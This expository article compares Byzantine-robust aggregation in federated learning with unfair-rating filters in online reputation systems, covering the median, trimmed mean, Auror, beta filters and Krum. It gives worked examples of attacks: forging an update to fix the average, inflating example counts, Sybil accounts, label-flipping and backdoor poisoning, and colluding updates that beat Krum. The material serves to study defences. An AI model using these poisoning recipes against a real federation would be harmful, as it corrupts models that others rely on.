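# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning as an unfair-rating problem

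## Model updates and ratings as reports from untrusted sources

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records, and a central server merges the results. Since the server has no access to the records, it cannot directly check whether a result came from honest training. The operator of an online reputation system is in a similar position. An auction site, for example, combines thousands of buyers' ratings into one score per seller without having observed the sales.

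Byzantine-robust aggregation methods let a server combine model updates even when some participants are faulty or hostile. Researchers on reputation systems have developed their own methods for what they call the unfair rating problem, and several groups have applied techniques from ratings to federated learning. How well a technique transfers depends on which parts of the two systems correspond, and there are two quite different ways to match them.

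### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and standard form. They call each participant a client. The model is a list of d numbers, its parameters. Two small models for recognising handwritten digits in their experiments had 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters.

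In each round, the server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current parameters. Each client computes the loss, which measures how badly the model does on that client's own examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of d numbers that give how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so moving every parameter a little against its gradient lowers the loss. The client takes one or more such steps, then sends the server its update, the d numbers it proposes adding to the parameters. The server averages the updates, giving client i the weight mᵢ/m, where mᵢ is the number of examples that client holds and m is the total for the round, and adds the average to the parameters. An aggregation rule is any function that turns the n updates of a round into one, and this weighted average is the simplest in common use.

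Suppose three clients train a model with a single parameter w. They hold equally many examples, and the best values of w for their data are 2, 3 and 4. Each client's loss is half the squared distance between w and its best value, and each client takes a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.5. From w = 0 the updates are +1, +1.5 and +2. The server averages them and moves the model to 1.5. The next updates are +0.25, +0.75 and +1.25, which move the model to 2.25, and later rounds bring it closer to 3. At w = 3 the clients still send −0.5, 0 and +0.5. All three are honest, but their updates differ even at the value that minimizes their average loss. McMahan and colleagues call data that varies between clients in this way non-IID, meaning that the examples on one device are not a random sample from the whole population, and they treat it as a basic property of federated learning.

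"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" did not address hostile clients. It listed clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates" among the practical problems beyond its scope.

### Byzantine clients and the failure of averaging

A Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything at all, through fault or intent. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on one plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". The number of Byzantine clients is f, and their share is δ = f/n.

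In the Byzantine generals problem, all loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. The first requirement is hard to meet because a traitor can tell one general "attack" and another "retreat". Lamport and colleagues proved that, with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. In federated learning, a single trusted server removes this difficulty because every client sends its update to the same place, but the server must still prevent a few malicious clients from causing a bad result. Lamport and colleagues did not try to define a bad plan. For a choice between attack and retreat, they proposed a majority vote and observed that a few traitors can change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice is bad. This reasoning does not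 extend to model updates, because the server chooses among infinitely many values and an average can land far outside anything an honest client proposed.

How far outside is the subject of a short proof by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. It covers every aggregation rule of the form

F = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the updates and the weights λ are fixed numbers other than zero. Let U be any list of d numbers whatever, and let client n be Byzantine. It sends

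uₙ = (U − λ₁u₁ − … − λₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and F equals U, so one client has chosen the outcome.

Suppose five clients each send an update for two parameters, and the server gives each update a weight of 1/5. Four honest clients send (0.9, −0.2), (1.1, −0.1), (1.0, −0.3) and (1.0, −0.2), which sum to (4.0, −0.8) and average (1.0, −0.2). The fifth client is malicious and wants the model to move by (−3, 5). It multiplies that target by five, subtracts the honest sum, and sends the result, (−19, 25.8). The five updates then sum to (−15, 25) and average (−3, 5).

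The proof assumes that the malicious client has seen everyone else's updates, and Blanchard and colleagues do give their attackers full knowledge and the ability to collude. But the attack depends little on this assumption. If the client guesses the honest average as (0.8, 0), which is wrong in both coordinates, it sends (−18.2, 25) and the outcome is (−2.84, 4.84). The error in the result is no larger than the error in the guess. Adding honest clients does not help much either, since the attacker only has to scale up what it sends. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel the attack by setting λₙ to zero, but it would need a way to tell which client to drop.

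A malicious client can also exploit the aggregation weights. The usual rule weights each client by the number of examples it reports, which the server cannot check because it cannot see the data. If four honest clients report 100 examples each and a malicious one reports 9,600, the malicious client gets 96% of the weight and can dominate the aggregate with an update of ordinary size. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources*, cite earlier work by Portnoy and Hendler that addresses this kind of misreporting by capping the weights.

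A malicious client can attack the model without forging its update. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes model poisoning, where the client manipulates the numbers it sends, from data poisoning, where it corrupts its training examples, for instance by relabelling every apple as a banana, and then trains as usual. It also distinguishes untargeted attacks, which degrade the whole model, from targeted ones, which produce errors on chosen inputs. A backdoor is a targeted attack that is especially hard to notice because the model behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in the input.

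### Ratings and the ways to corrupt them

*Reputation Systems*, by Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000), defines a reputation system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about how people have behaved in the past. Its main example is the auction site eBay, where buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after each sale, and the site showed the running total beside each name. Such a system needs participants who stay around long enough for a record to matter, a way to capture feedback and show it to others, and people who act on what they see. Resnick and colleagues acknowledged that it "shouldn't work in theory". Raters have little reason to bother, a group of sellers can praise one another, and anyone with a bad record can register again under a new name.

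An unfair rating is one that does not report the rater's real experience. *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings* (Zhang, 2011) describes the unfair rating problem as arising as soon as a buyer judges sellers by other buyers' ratings. Ballot stuffing is giving unfairly high ratings to promote a seller, and bad-mouthing is giving unfairly low ones to drive a seller out of the market.

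Both terms go back to Dellarocas (2000), in *Immunizing Online Reputation Reporting Systems Against Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior*, who described four forms of manipulation. Ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing are the two that raters commit. Sellers commit the other two, and there every rating may be honest. In negative discrimination a seller treats almost everyone well and a few chosen buyers badly. In positive discrimination a seller gives a favoured few exceptional service and everyone else an ordinary one, so that the favoured few pull up the score. (His own remedy for ballot stuffing, a filter that discards the higher of two clusters of ratings, does little against bad-mouthing.)

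The list has since grown to include attacks that exploit identity and timing. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) names Sybil attacks (one party runs many identities), whitewashing (someone abandons a bad record and starts over), collusion, bad-mouthing, and oscillation (someone builds up a good record to exploit it).

Sybil identities matter more to ratings than the averaging proof suggests, because a rating scale is bounded. Changing one rating among n on a scale of one to five stars moves the average by at most 4/n, so a dishonest rater needs many accounts, and on some systems these are easy to create. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries on the Ethereum blockchain where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, list themselves and collect feedback. The registries have been live since January 2026, and *AgentValve* (2026)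 reports that their feedback rarely includes any declared evidence that the reviewer and the agent ever dealt with each other. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) recomputed the agents' scores without the feedback it had flagged as coming from Sybil reviewers. The main effect was that scores disappeared, because no other feedback was left to compute them from. *AgentValve* puts the share of rated agents left without a score at 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% in the three sets of records measured. In federated learning, creating extra accounts raises f, the number of malicious clients. Since n counts accounts, requiring fewer than half the clients to be malicious sets no minimum on how many people control them.

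### Client as rater, client as rated party

In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) distinguishes referral trust, such as trusting someone to recommend a good car mechanic, from functional trust, such as trusting someone to be a good mechanic. In a marketplace, the two usually apply to different people. A federated client gives the server only its update, which the server can treat either as a recommendation or as a piece of work.

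A client can be treated as a rater whose update recommends, in d numbers, how the model should change. The aggregated update is then the score. *RobustFed* (Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong, 2021) makes this explicit by borrowing from crowdsourcing, where many workers answer the same questions and the correct answers are unknown. In its example, three workers answer a numerical question with 1.72, 1.70 and 1.90. The true value is 1.72 and the plain average is 1.77. Over five questions the third worker repeatedly differs from the other two, and a method that estimates reliability along with the answers returns 1.72. In federated learning, each client is a worker and each model parameter is a question. The server starts with the median of the clients' values and equal reliability for all clients. It then alternates between re-estimating each client's reliability from the distance between its answers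 and the current estimate, and re-estimating the answers with more weight on the reliable clients.

Nguyen and colleagues derive a similar procedure from a statistical model in which every update is the true update plus random noise, with a different amount of noise for each client. Their derivation also shows that when clients draw independent samples from the same source and differ only in how many examples they hold, the best estimate is exactly the average weighted by mᵢ/m. When the noise levels are unknown, the server has to infer them, and each client's weight becomes one divided by the squared distance between its update and the current consensus.

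Both procedures identify bad reports by their distance from the rest, so, like rating filters, they assume that most reports are honest. In an example from Zhang, four buyers rate a dishonest seller, one truthfully with 0 and three falsely with 1. The beta reputation score, a standard formula, adds one to the number of good ratings and two to the total number of ratings, giving (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. The filter used with this formula compares each buyer's rating with that score and accepts the three false ratings as fair. Tahmasebian and colleagues therefore assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

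If an update is treated as a piece of work, the client corresponds to the seller, and the server keeps a score for the client from round to round. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) bases this score on how consistently a client performs, how unusual its updates look and how it behaves over time. The server includes trusted clients fully, suspicious ones in part and untrusted ones not at all. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) applies the beta formula from rating research to pass-or-fail outcomes. Ignoring its discounting of old outcomes, a client with seven passes and one failure would score 0.8, the same as a seller with seven good ratings and one bad.

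In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, a group of evaluators with a public benchmark issues those verdicts. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) leave them to the aggregation rule. A client's score rises when the rule accepts its update and falls when the rule rejects it. They criticize earlier systems for letting a stealthy client, whose updates pass as normal, build up trust round after round. Tying the score to the rule prevents clients from gaining trust that the rule's decisions don't support, but a client that fools the rule still earns a good record, and an honest client that the rule misjudges earns a bad one.

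| | Online marketplace | Client as rater | Client as rated party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | buyer | client | server, aggregation rule or evaluators |
| Rated party | seller | the shared model, parameter by parameter | client |
| Rating | +1, 0, −1 or a number of stars | update of d numbers | verdict on one client's update in one round |
| Score | the seller's total or average | aggregated update | the client's running reputation |
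| Collusion | sellers praise one another | malicious clients push the same parameters the same way | malicious clients send similar updates so that each looks normal, or evaluators vouch for their friends |
| Taste difference | buyers want different things | honest clients' data favour different parameter values | an honest client with unusual data gets poor verdicts |

When a client acts as the rater, ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing become the same attack. Neither high nor low parameter values are inherently good, so pushing a parameter up is as useful to an attacker as pushing it down, and a defence that trims only high values would be worthless. When the server rates the clients, the two attacks are distinct again. In ballot stuffing, a malicious client wins approval it does not deserve, and in bad-mouthing, malicious clients shift the consensus until an honest client looks deviant. Negative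 discrimination also has a counterpart in the backdoor, which makes a model handle nearly all inputs well and a chosen few badly.

Keeping a score also requires a history of each client, which the original design of federated learning did not keep. Resnick and colleagues put long-lived participants first among the requirements of a reputation system. McMahan and colleagues noted that averaging does not require knowing where an update came from, and suggested that, for privacy, clients could send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. They expected each phone to take part in only a few rounds a day, and saw no reason to store an update after use. A server that follows this advice can still treat clients as raters within a round, but it has no history on which to rate them.

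### Where the comparison breaks down

A rating is one number or a few, while an update has at least thousands of coordinates and, in large models, billions. Suppose honest clients' values for each parameter scatter around their mean with standard deviation σ. The distance between a typical honest update and the mean is then about σ√d, or about 1,290σ for the digit model with 1,663,370 parameters. A malicious client that copies an ordinary honest update and moves a single parameter by 100σ raises that distance only to about 1,294σ. An outlier that large would be obvious among star ratings, but it would barely affect a rule that uses only the distance between whole updates. The extra coordinates do help the server estimate a client's noise level. Nguyen and colleagues can do this from a single round by pooling all the client's coordinates, whereas an auction site may wait months for a few ratings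 from the same buyer.

The server's output also changes what clients report next, since honest clients compute their next updates at the new model. In the one-parameter example, suppose malicious clients add 0.1 to the averaged update in every round. Once w passes 3, the honest updates become negative, and the model settles at 3.2, where an honest average of −0.1 cancels the attack. If the attack stops, the remaining error halves each round. A seller's score does not correct itself this way, because a false rating stays in the total and honest buyers' old ratings do not change to offset it. Reputation does affect the behaviour of sellers who want future custom, but each rating still refers to a completed sale. The self-correction in the example depends on a loss with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and an attack in one round may leave the model in a different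 valley, from which honest updates lead somewhere else.

The third difference favours the server, which can sometimes test an update objectively by applying it to a copy of the model and measuring whether the copy does better on examples set aside for the purpose. Nobody can prove a buyer wrong about whether a hotel room was charming, and Jøsang remarks that robustness would be much simpler to achieve if ratings rested on objective criteria. However, the server needs suitable examples for this test. Nguyen and colleagues describe a federation of medical diagnosis centres, each with its own patients, where assembling a common reference set would be infeasible and would breach the privacy that led the centres to federate. Tahmasebian and colleagues likewise assume a server with no validation data, which, like the auction site, can only compare the reports with one another.

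## Median and trimmed mean compared with rating filters that cut the extremes

A server that can only compare clients' reports with one another can use the coordinate-wise median or the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. For each parameter, both methods sort the n values that clients sent and limit the influence of the values at either end. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) works out how much accuracy these methods lose. Filters for unfair ratings also cut extreme reports, but they are usually designed to identify which reports are unfair before removing any.

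### Definitions and breakdown points

Let x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ be the sorted values for one parameter. The median is the middle value, or the average of the middle two when n is even:

median = xₕ₊₁ if n = 2h + 1, and (xₕ + xₕ₊₁)/2 if n = 2h.

The trimmed mean drops the t lowest and the t highest values and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (xₜ₊₁ + xₜ₊₂ + … + xₙ₋ₜ) / (n − 2t).

With t = 0 this is the plain mean, and with t as large as possible it is the median.

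The breakdown point of a rule is the share of bad reports beyond which they can move its output arbitrarily far. The plain mean has a breakdown point of zero, since one client can choose the result. The median has a breakdown point of one half. If fewer than half of the values are malicious, they cannot fill either half of the sorted list, so the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The trimmed mean, which drops the t largest and t smallest of n values, has a breakdown point of t/n. If f values are malicious and f is at most t, any malicious value that survives the cut has t values above it and t below it. Only f − 1 of the other values are malicious, so at least one value on each side is honest.

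Suppose seven honest buyers rate a seller 4, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4 and 5, which average 4.14, and three competitors posing as buyers each give a 1. The mean of the ten ratings is 3.2 and the median is 4. A trimmed mean with t = 3 removes the three 1s, but it also removes a 4 and both 5s, and the remaining 3, 4, 4 and 4 average 3.75. Neither rule recovers the honest mean. Because the competitors' ratings are all low, trimming equally from both ends also removes the highest honest ratings.

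Suppose the same ten numbers are the values that ten clients propose for one model parameter. Unlike ratings, these values have no fixed range, so the three malicious clients can send −1,000 instead of 1. The mean falls to −297.1, while the median stays at 4 and the trimmed mean at 3.75. The server repeats the calculation for each of the d parameters, and the clients at the extremes usually differ from one parameter to the next. Trimming therefore removes individual values rather than whole clients, so a client trimmed for one parameter can still count in full for others.

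### Exaggeration against a median

Suppose that only the seven honest buyers rate the product, and that the one who gave a 3 wants the published score to be as close to 3 as possible. If the site publishes the mean, this buyer gains by exaggerating. Reporting 1 instead of 3 lowers the mean from 4.14 to 3.86, and if the scale had no minimum, reporting −5 would lower it to exactly 3. If the site publishes the median, which is 4, reporting 1 or −5 changes nothing because the buyer's 3 is already below it. Only a report above 4 could move the median, and only upward. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a buyer above the median, and a buyer whose opinion is the median already has the preferred score. So whatever the others report, no buyer can bring the median closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

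This holds exactly when n is odd. With an even number of reports, a rater who holds one of the two middle values can gain by misreporting. If two raters hold opinions of 2 and 4, the score is 3, and the second rater can raise it to 4 by reporting 6. A server can remove the incentive by always taking the lower of the two middle values.

The median also gives colluders a reason to prefer moderate ratings to extreme ones. In *Building Trust in Online Rating Systems Through Signal Modeling*, Yang, Sun and colleagues consider an object of true quality 3 on a five-point scale, with N honest raters who all give it a 3 and M colluders who want to lift the average above 3.5. The colluders need M > N/3 if they give 5s, but three times as many, M > N, if they give 4s. Under a median, neither 4s nor 5s move the score until M reaches N, so extreme ratings lose their advantage, and they are easier for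 a filter to catch. Yang and colleagues consider moderate bias the harder case for filters that compare ratings with the majority.

In federated learning, the median protects against selfish clients as well as hostile ones. A hospital that wants the shared model to fit its own patients gains nothing by exaggerating its value for a parameter, provided each parameter affects its loss separately. But suppose a client's loss depends only on the sum of two parameters, which should be 8, and its honest values are 4 and 4. If the other clients hold the median of the first parameter at 3, the client would prefer 5 for the second. If its honest value for the second parameter is the median, it can move the median towards 5 by sending 5.

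A client that only wants to do damage gains nothing by sending −1,000 instead of a value just below the median. In the example with three malicious clients, the median is 4 whether they send −1,000 or 3.9. However, their presence changes which honest values are in the middle. Without them, the median is the fourth-lowest honest value, and with them it lies between the second- and third-lowest. Four of the seven honest values are 4s, so the median is 4 in both cases. When honest values are more spread out, the shift produces an error that grows with the spread and the share of malicious clients.

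### Error rates

Yin and colleagues put numbers on this error for the case where every client holds s examples, all drawn independently from the same source. They measure the distance between the parameters the server ends up with and the best possible ones. For a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, and leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on d, the errors are

trimmed mean: δ/√s + 1/√(sn)

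median: δ/√s + 1/√(sn) + 1/s.

The term 1/√(sn) is ordinary sampling error. The clients hold sn examples between them, so the error would be about this size even if they were all honest. The term δ/√s is the error that malicious clients can add. A gradient averaged over s examples differs from the true one by about 1/√s, and if a share δ of the clients are malicious, they can shift the result by about δ times that difference. The term 1/s arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Averaging over more examples makes the distribution of client gradients less skewed, so this term shrinks fastest as s grows.

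With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and 25 examples each, the damage and sampling terms are each 0.02, and the median's extra term is 0.04, equal to their sum. With 10,000 examples each, the damage and sampling terms each fall to 0.001 and the extra term to 0.0001. Adding clients while keeping the same share malicious shrinks only the sampling term. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can have a better error rate than δ/√s + 1/√(sn). The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and so does the median once each client holds at least as many examples as there are clients.

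The proofs assume conditions that a real federation may not meet. For the trimmed mean, t must be at least f, and very large values must be rare in honest gradients. The proof for the median requires neither, but it limits how skewed the gradients can be and requires at least four honest clients for every parameter. Yin and colleagues tested a logistic regression on MNIST, a model with 7,850 parameters, using 40 clients. The proof therefore doesn't cover this test, and the case for the median in that setting rests on the measured accuracy.

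In those tests the malicious clients trained on reversed labels, so that a 0 became a 9, and sent the resulting gradients, which were not extreme. With 40 clients, two of them malicious, plain averaging reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% when all clients were honest. The median raised accuracy to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%. With a convolutional neural network and 10 clients, one of them malicious, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 94.3% to 77.3%. The trimmed mean raised it to 90.7%, but the median only to 87.4%. The trimmed mean had an advantage in both tests because its trimming level was set to the true number of malicious clients.

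The number of parameters matters more than these rates suggest. Malicious clients can shift the median slightly in every coordinate of an update, and d small errors add up to a distance √d times as large. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) makes a weaker assumption than Yin and colleagues, that the honest variance in any single direction is at most σ². The error of a coordinate-wise rule can then be as large as about σ√(δd), while the best rules achieve about σ√δ regardless of the number of parameters. The ratio, √d, is again about 1,290 for the larger digit model. This is a worst case, but it is a reason to examine whole updates, as Krum and its successors do.

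### Filters that split reports into two clusters

Dellarocas's filter for ballot stuffing selects raters with similar tastes, splits their ratings of a seller into two clusters and discards the higher one. On the ten ratings above, it would separate the 1s from the rest, throw out all seven honest ratings and give the seller a score of 1. Dellarocas's remedy for unfairly low ratings, as Yang and colleagues describe it, is for the marketplace to conceal the identities of buyers and sellers from each other, so that a competitor cannot pick out the seller it wants to harm. Federated learning has no equivalent, since a client always knows which parameter each of its numbers will change.

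*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) describes a defence for collaborative training that closely resembles this filter but treats high and low values alike. For each parameter, the server divides the clients into two clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups values that lie close together, and treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. Applied once to the ten numbers, this would drop the three 1s and return the honest mean, 4.14, which is a better result than either the median or the trimmed mean gives.

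K-means always splits the clients into two clusters, even when all of them are honest. On the seven honest ratings alone, it would separate the two 5s, and dropping them would lower the average to 3.8. To guard against this, Auror's server ignores a parameter unless the two cluster centres are further apart than a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set at 0.02 for handwritten digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs. It then removes a client, and retrains without it, only if the client falls in the smaller cluster for more than half of the remaining parameters. In one digit experiment, 64 parameters passed the threshold, and two honest clients each fell in the smaller cluster for three of them. Auror kept both clients, whereas a rule that acted on each parameter separately would have discarded their values for those parameters.

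Shen and colleagues tested Auror on 30 clients, of whom 10% to 30% were malicious. In the digit experiments, the malicious clients filled their training data with copies of one digit labelled as another. With 30% malicious clients and no defence, the trained model misclassified an average of 96% of the targeted digits as the attackers intended. Auror identified every malicious client in both the digit and the traffic-sign experiments. After retraining, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, and overall accuracy fell by at most 3 points.

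These malicious clients were weaker than Byzantine ones because they used only data poisoning, could not see other clients' data, and mostly did not try to hide. When Shen and colleagues reduced the poisoning, so that a fifth of the clients were malicious and only 14% of each one's examples were mislabelled, Auror detected none of the malicious clients. The model then misclassified 34% of 5s as 3s, while its overall accuracy fell by only 3 points. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that evading detection makes the attack too weak to be worthwhile. That is reasonable if the attacker needs near-certain success, but an undetected error on a third of the chosen inputs would be enough for many purposes.

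### Filters that take account of evidence

Auror gives each client one vote per parameter, and the median and trimmed mean give each client one value. But buyers on an auction site may differ widely in how much they know about a seller, and the filter that Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska published in 2004 accounts for this. It works on ratings that are either positive or negative. If a rater has given a seller *a* positive and *b* negative ratings, the filter represents that rater by a beta distribution with parameters *a* + 1 and *b* + 1, which shows how plausible each possible rate of good service is, given that rater's experience alone. The more ratings the rater has given, the narrower the distribution.

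The site computes an overall score from everyone's ratings and checks whether each rater's own experience is compatible with it. For a small number q, it finds the q quantile of the rater's distribution, which has a share q of the probability below it, and the 1 − q quantile, which has a share q above it. If the overall score falls outside this range, the site drops the rater. It then recomputes the score from the remaining ratings and repeats the test until no one else fails. Weng, Miao and Goh (2005), in *Protecting Online Rating Systems from Unfair Ratings*, report that the filter's inventors found q = 1% a good balance. In Zhang's example, a rater with seven positive ratings and one negative has a range from 0.45 to 0.98.

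For a rater with b negative ratings and no positive ones, the upper end of the range is 1 − 0.01^(1/(b+1)). Suppose the overall score is 0.8. A rater with one negative rating has an upper limit of 0.90, so the site keeps the rating, since anyone can have one bad purchase from a seller with a good record. With two negative ratings the limit is 0.78, and the site drops the rater. With ten it is 0.34, far below the overall score. A trimmed mean over the raters' averages would treat all three raters the same, because each average is zero.

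The filter sometimes drops honest raters. If the seller provides good service 80% of the time, an honest buyer who makes two purchases has a 4% chance of two bad ones, and the site will then discard that buyer's ratings. A buyer who gives only good ratings is dropped after 20 of them, and an honest buyer with 20 purchases has about a 1.2% chance of that happening. So when the overall score is high, the filter drops raters after a shorter run of bad ratings than of good ones.

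A server could build a similar test for model parameters. Suppose the gradient of one parameter has a standard deviation of 10 across individual examples. The standard deviation is then 2 for a client that averages over 25 examples and 0.2 for one that averages over 2,500. A value 3 away from the consensus is unremarkable from the small client (1.5 standard deviations) but very suspicious from the large one (15). The median and the trimmed mean treat both values alike. However, as with the usual weighted average, the server cannot check these example counts. A malicious client that claims many examples faces a strict test, while one that claims few gets a lenient test but little weight in the average. An attacker could still avoid this trade-off by running many clients that each claim few examples.

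Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska's filter has a related weakness. The overall score counts individual ratings, so a rater who submits hundreds of them has a large effect on the standard the site uses to judge everyone else. In *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen call this flooding and list it, along with an unfair majority, among the situations the filter does not handle. One remedy is to limit how many ratings count from each person in a given period. Federated learning normally has a similar limit because each client sends one update per round.

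Repeating the test is also slow. In a simulation by Weng and colleagues, the filter took about 1.46 seconds to screen reports from 100 buyers, while their own single-pass method took 0.02 seconds. A federated server would have to run such a test for each of d parameters. However, the faster method compares how uncertain each report is. A buyer who reports good service eight times out of ten is exactly as uncertain as one who reports bad service eight times out of ten, so the method can't tell the two apart. The older filter therefore did better against bad-mouthing, though worse against ballot stuffing.

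### Choosing how much to trim

The trimmed mean needs a trimming level t before training starts, while the number of malicious clients f is usually unknown. The ten reports above show what happens when the server guesses too low:

| Values trimmed from each end (t) | Result with three 1s | Result with three values of −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 3.20 | −297.1 |
| 1 | 3.25 | −247.0 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −163.5 |
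| 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 (median) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

A rating site that trims two reports when it should have trimmed three makes a small error, because the star scale limits how extreme the remaining report can be. In federated learning, a client can send a value of any size. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) proved in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that the error of a trimmed mean has no upper limit when the server trims fewer values from each end (t) than there are Byzantine clients (f), and that the trained model can be arbitrarily bad as a result.

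Overestimating the number of malicious clients also adds error, though a limited amount. Suppose 100 clients send values for one parameter, 60 of them 0 and 40 of them 1, and the server uses a rule that must withstand 40 malicious clients. If the 40 clients sending 1 are all malicious, the honest clients agree perfectly and the rule has to return exactly 0. If everyone is honest, the server receives the same 100 numbers, so the rule still returns 0, although the right answer is 0.4. The squared error is then 0.16 and the honest variance is 0.24, a ratio of two thirds. The robustness coefficient κ is the worst-case value of this ratio.

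Chen and colleagues generalize the argument to any rule that can withstand t malicious clients when f are actually present, with f no larger than t. They show that κ is at least

t / (n − f − t).

With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the bound is 0.125 if the server assumes the correct number of malicious clients. It rises to 0.29 if the server assumes 20 and to 0.8 if it assumes 40. Chen and colleagues also found a rule that compares whole updates and has a κ at most 84 times the bound. Because 84 is a large factor, the result shows how the unavoidable error grows with t but not how large it is in practice. The error of the trained model grows in the same proportion.

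The median does not require choosing t because it always guards against the largest possible number of malicious clients. When all 100 clients are honest, the median has a κ of 49/51, or about 0.96, while a trimmed mean with t = 10 has a κ of 10/90, or about 0.11. The median's worst case is a 51-to-49 split, where it takes the majority's value. Because κ multiplies the variance among honest clients, overestimating f adds little error when clients hold similar data and much more when some honest clients hold unusual data.

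Chen and colleagues recommend never underestimating f and overestimating it as little as possible. A server can follow this advice only if it has some basis for an upper limit on f, such as the cost of opening an account or a contract with each participating hospital. The cluster filter and the beta filter don't need an exact count, but both assume an honest majority and need a threshold. This is the distance between cluster centres in Auror and the quantile q in the beta filter, and the right value depends on how much honest reports normally differ. An auction site can learn this from past sales. In federated learning, honest updates change in size and spread as the model improves, so a distance threshold that detects attacks in the first rounds of training may be too large to detect them later.

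## Krum and other rules that compare whole updates

Because the median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately, they can return an update that no client sent. If three clients send (8, 0, 0), (0, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 8), the median of every parameter is 0, so the model does not change. Other rules treat a client's d numbers as one point in d-dimensional space and compare the points with one another. They evaluate each update as a whole, much as some rating filters accept or reject all of a rater's ratings together.

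### Krum on seven updates

Krum is the best known of these rules. Blanchard and colleagues introduced it alongside their proof that averaging fails, and named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.

Krum developed from a simpler rule, which returns the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That rule withstands one malicious client but not two. In the table below, clients A to E are honest, and their updates average (2.4, 1.6). Client Y sends a point far away, which moves the average of all seven updates to (−3, −2), and client X sends that average. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the rule returns X's update.

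| Client | Update | Squared distance to all six others | Squared distance to the three nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1,447 | 7 |
| B | (2, 1) | 1,510 | 3 |
| C | (2, 2) | 1,559 | 5 |
| D | (3, 1) | 1,587 | 7 |
| E | (4, 3) | 1,790 | 18 |
| X (malicious) | (−3, −2) | 1,272 | 100 |
| Y (malicious) | (−30, −20) | 8,643 | 3,920 |

Krum leaves the distant points out. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates. It then gives each client i the score

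s(i) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates uⱼ nearest to uᵢ

and returns the update with the lowest score, exactly as the client sent it. Here n is 7 and f is 2, so each score adds up three distances, as in the last column. Krum returns B's update, (2, 1). Y no longer helps X, because Y is on no honest client's list.

The colluders do better by moving closer. If X and Y both send (1.1, 0), their squared distances are zero to each other, 1.01 to A and 1.81 to B, so each scores 2.82. That beats B's score of 3, so Krum returns (1.1, 0), which is 2.06 from the honest mean, slightly closer than the honest client E at 2.13. If X and Y move slightly farther away, to (0, 0), their score rises to 7 and Krum returns B's update again.

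### The condition on f, the proof and the cost

Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, which makes the number of neighbours, n − f − 2, larger than f. The neighbours of a malicious update therefore cannot all be malicious, so Krum can select a malicious update only if it lies near at least one honest update.

Blanchard and colleagues use this to prove a bound. If a malicious update wins, its score is no higher than that of any honest client. An honest client's list leaves out f + 1 clients, and at most f of those are malicious, so at least one honest client is at least as far away as everyone on the list. Every distance in the honest client's score is therefore at most a distance between two honest clients. This also limits the winner's score, however the malicious clients choose their updates.

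They conclude that Krum's output points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient g, provided that the gradient is long enough compared with the honest scatter:

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where η depends on n and f. For 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, η is about 19.6. With the larger digit model, where √d is about 1,290, the gradient would have to be longer than about 25,000σ. Clients can reduce σ by averaging over more examples, but a hundredfold increase in examples reduces it only tenfold. The gradient also shrinks as training approaches a good model. Blanchard and colleagues accordingly prove only that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, within which malicious clients can use the noise to steer it.

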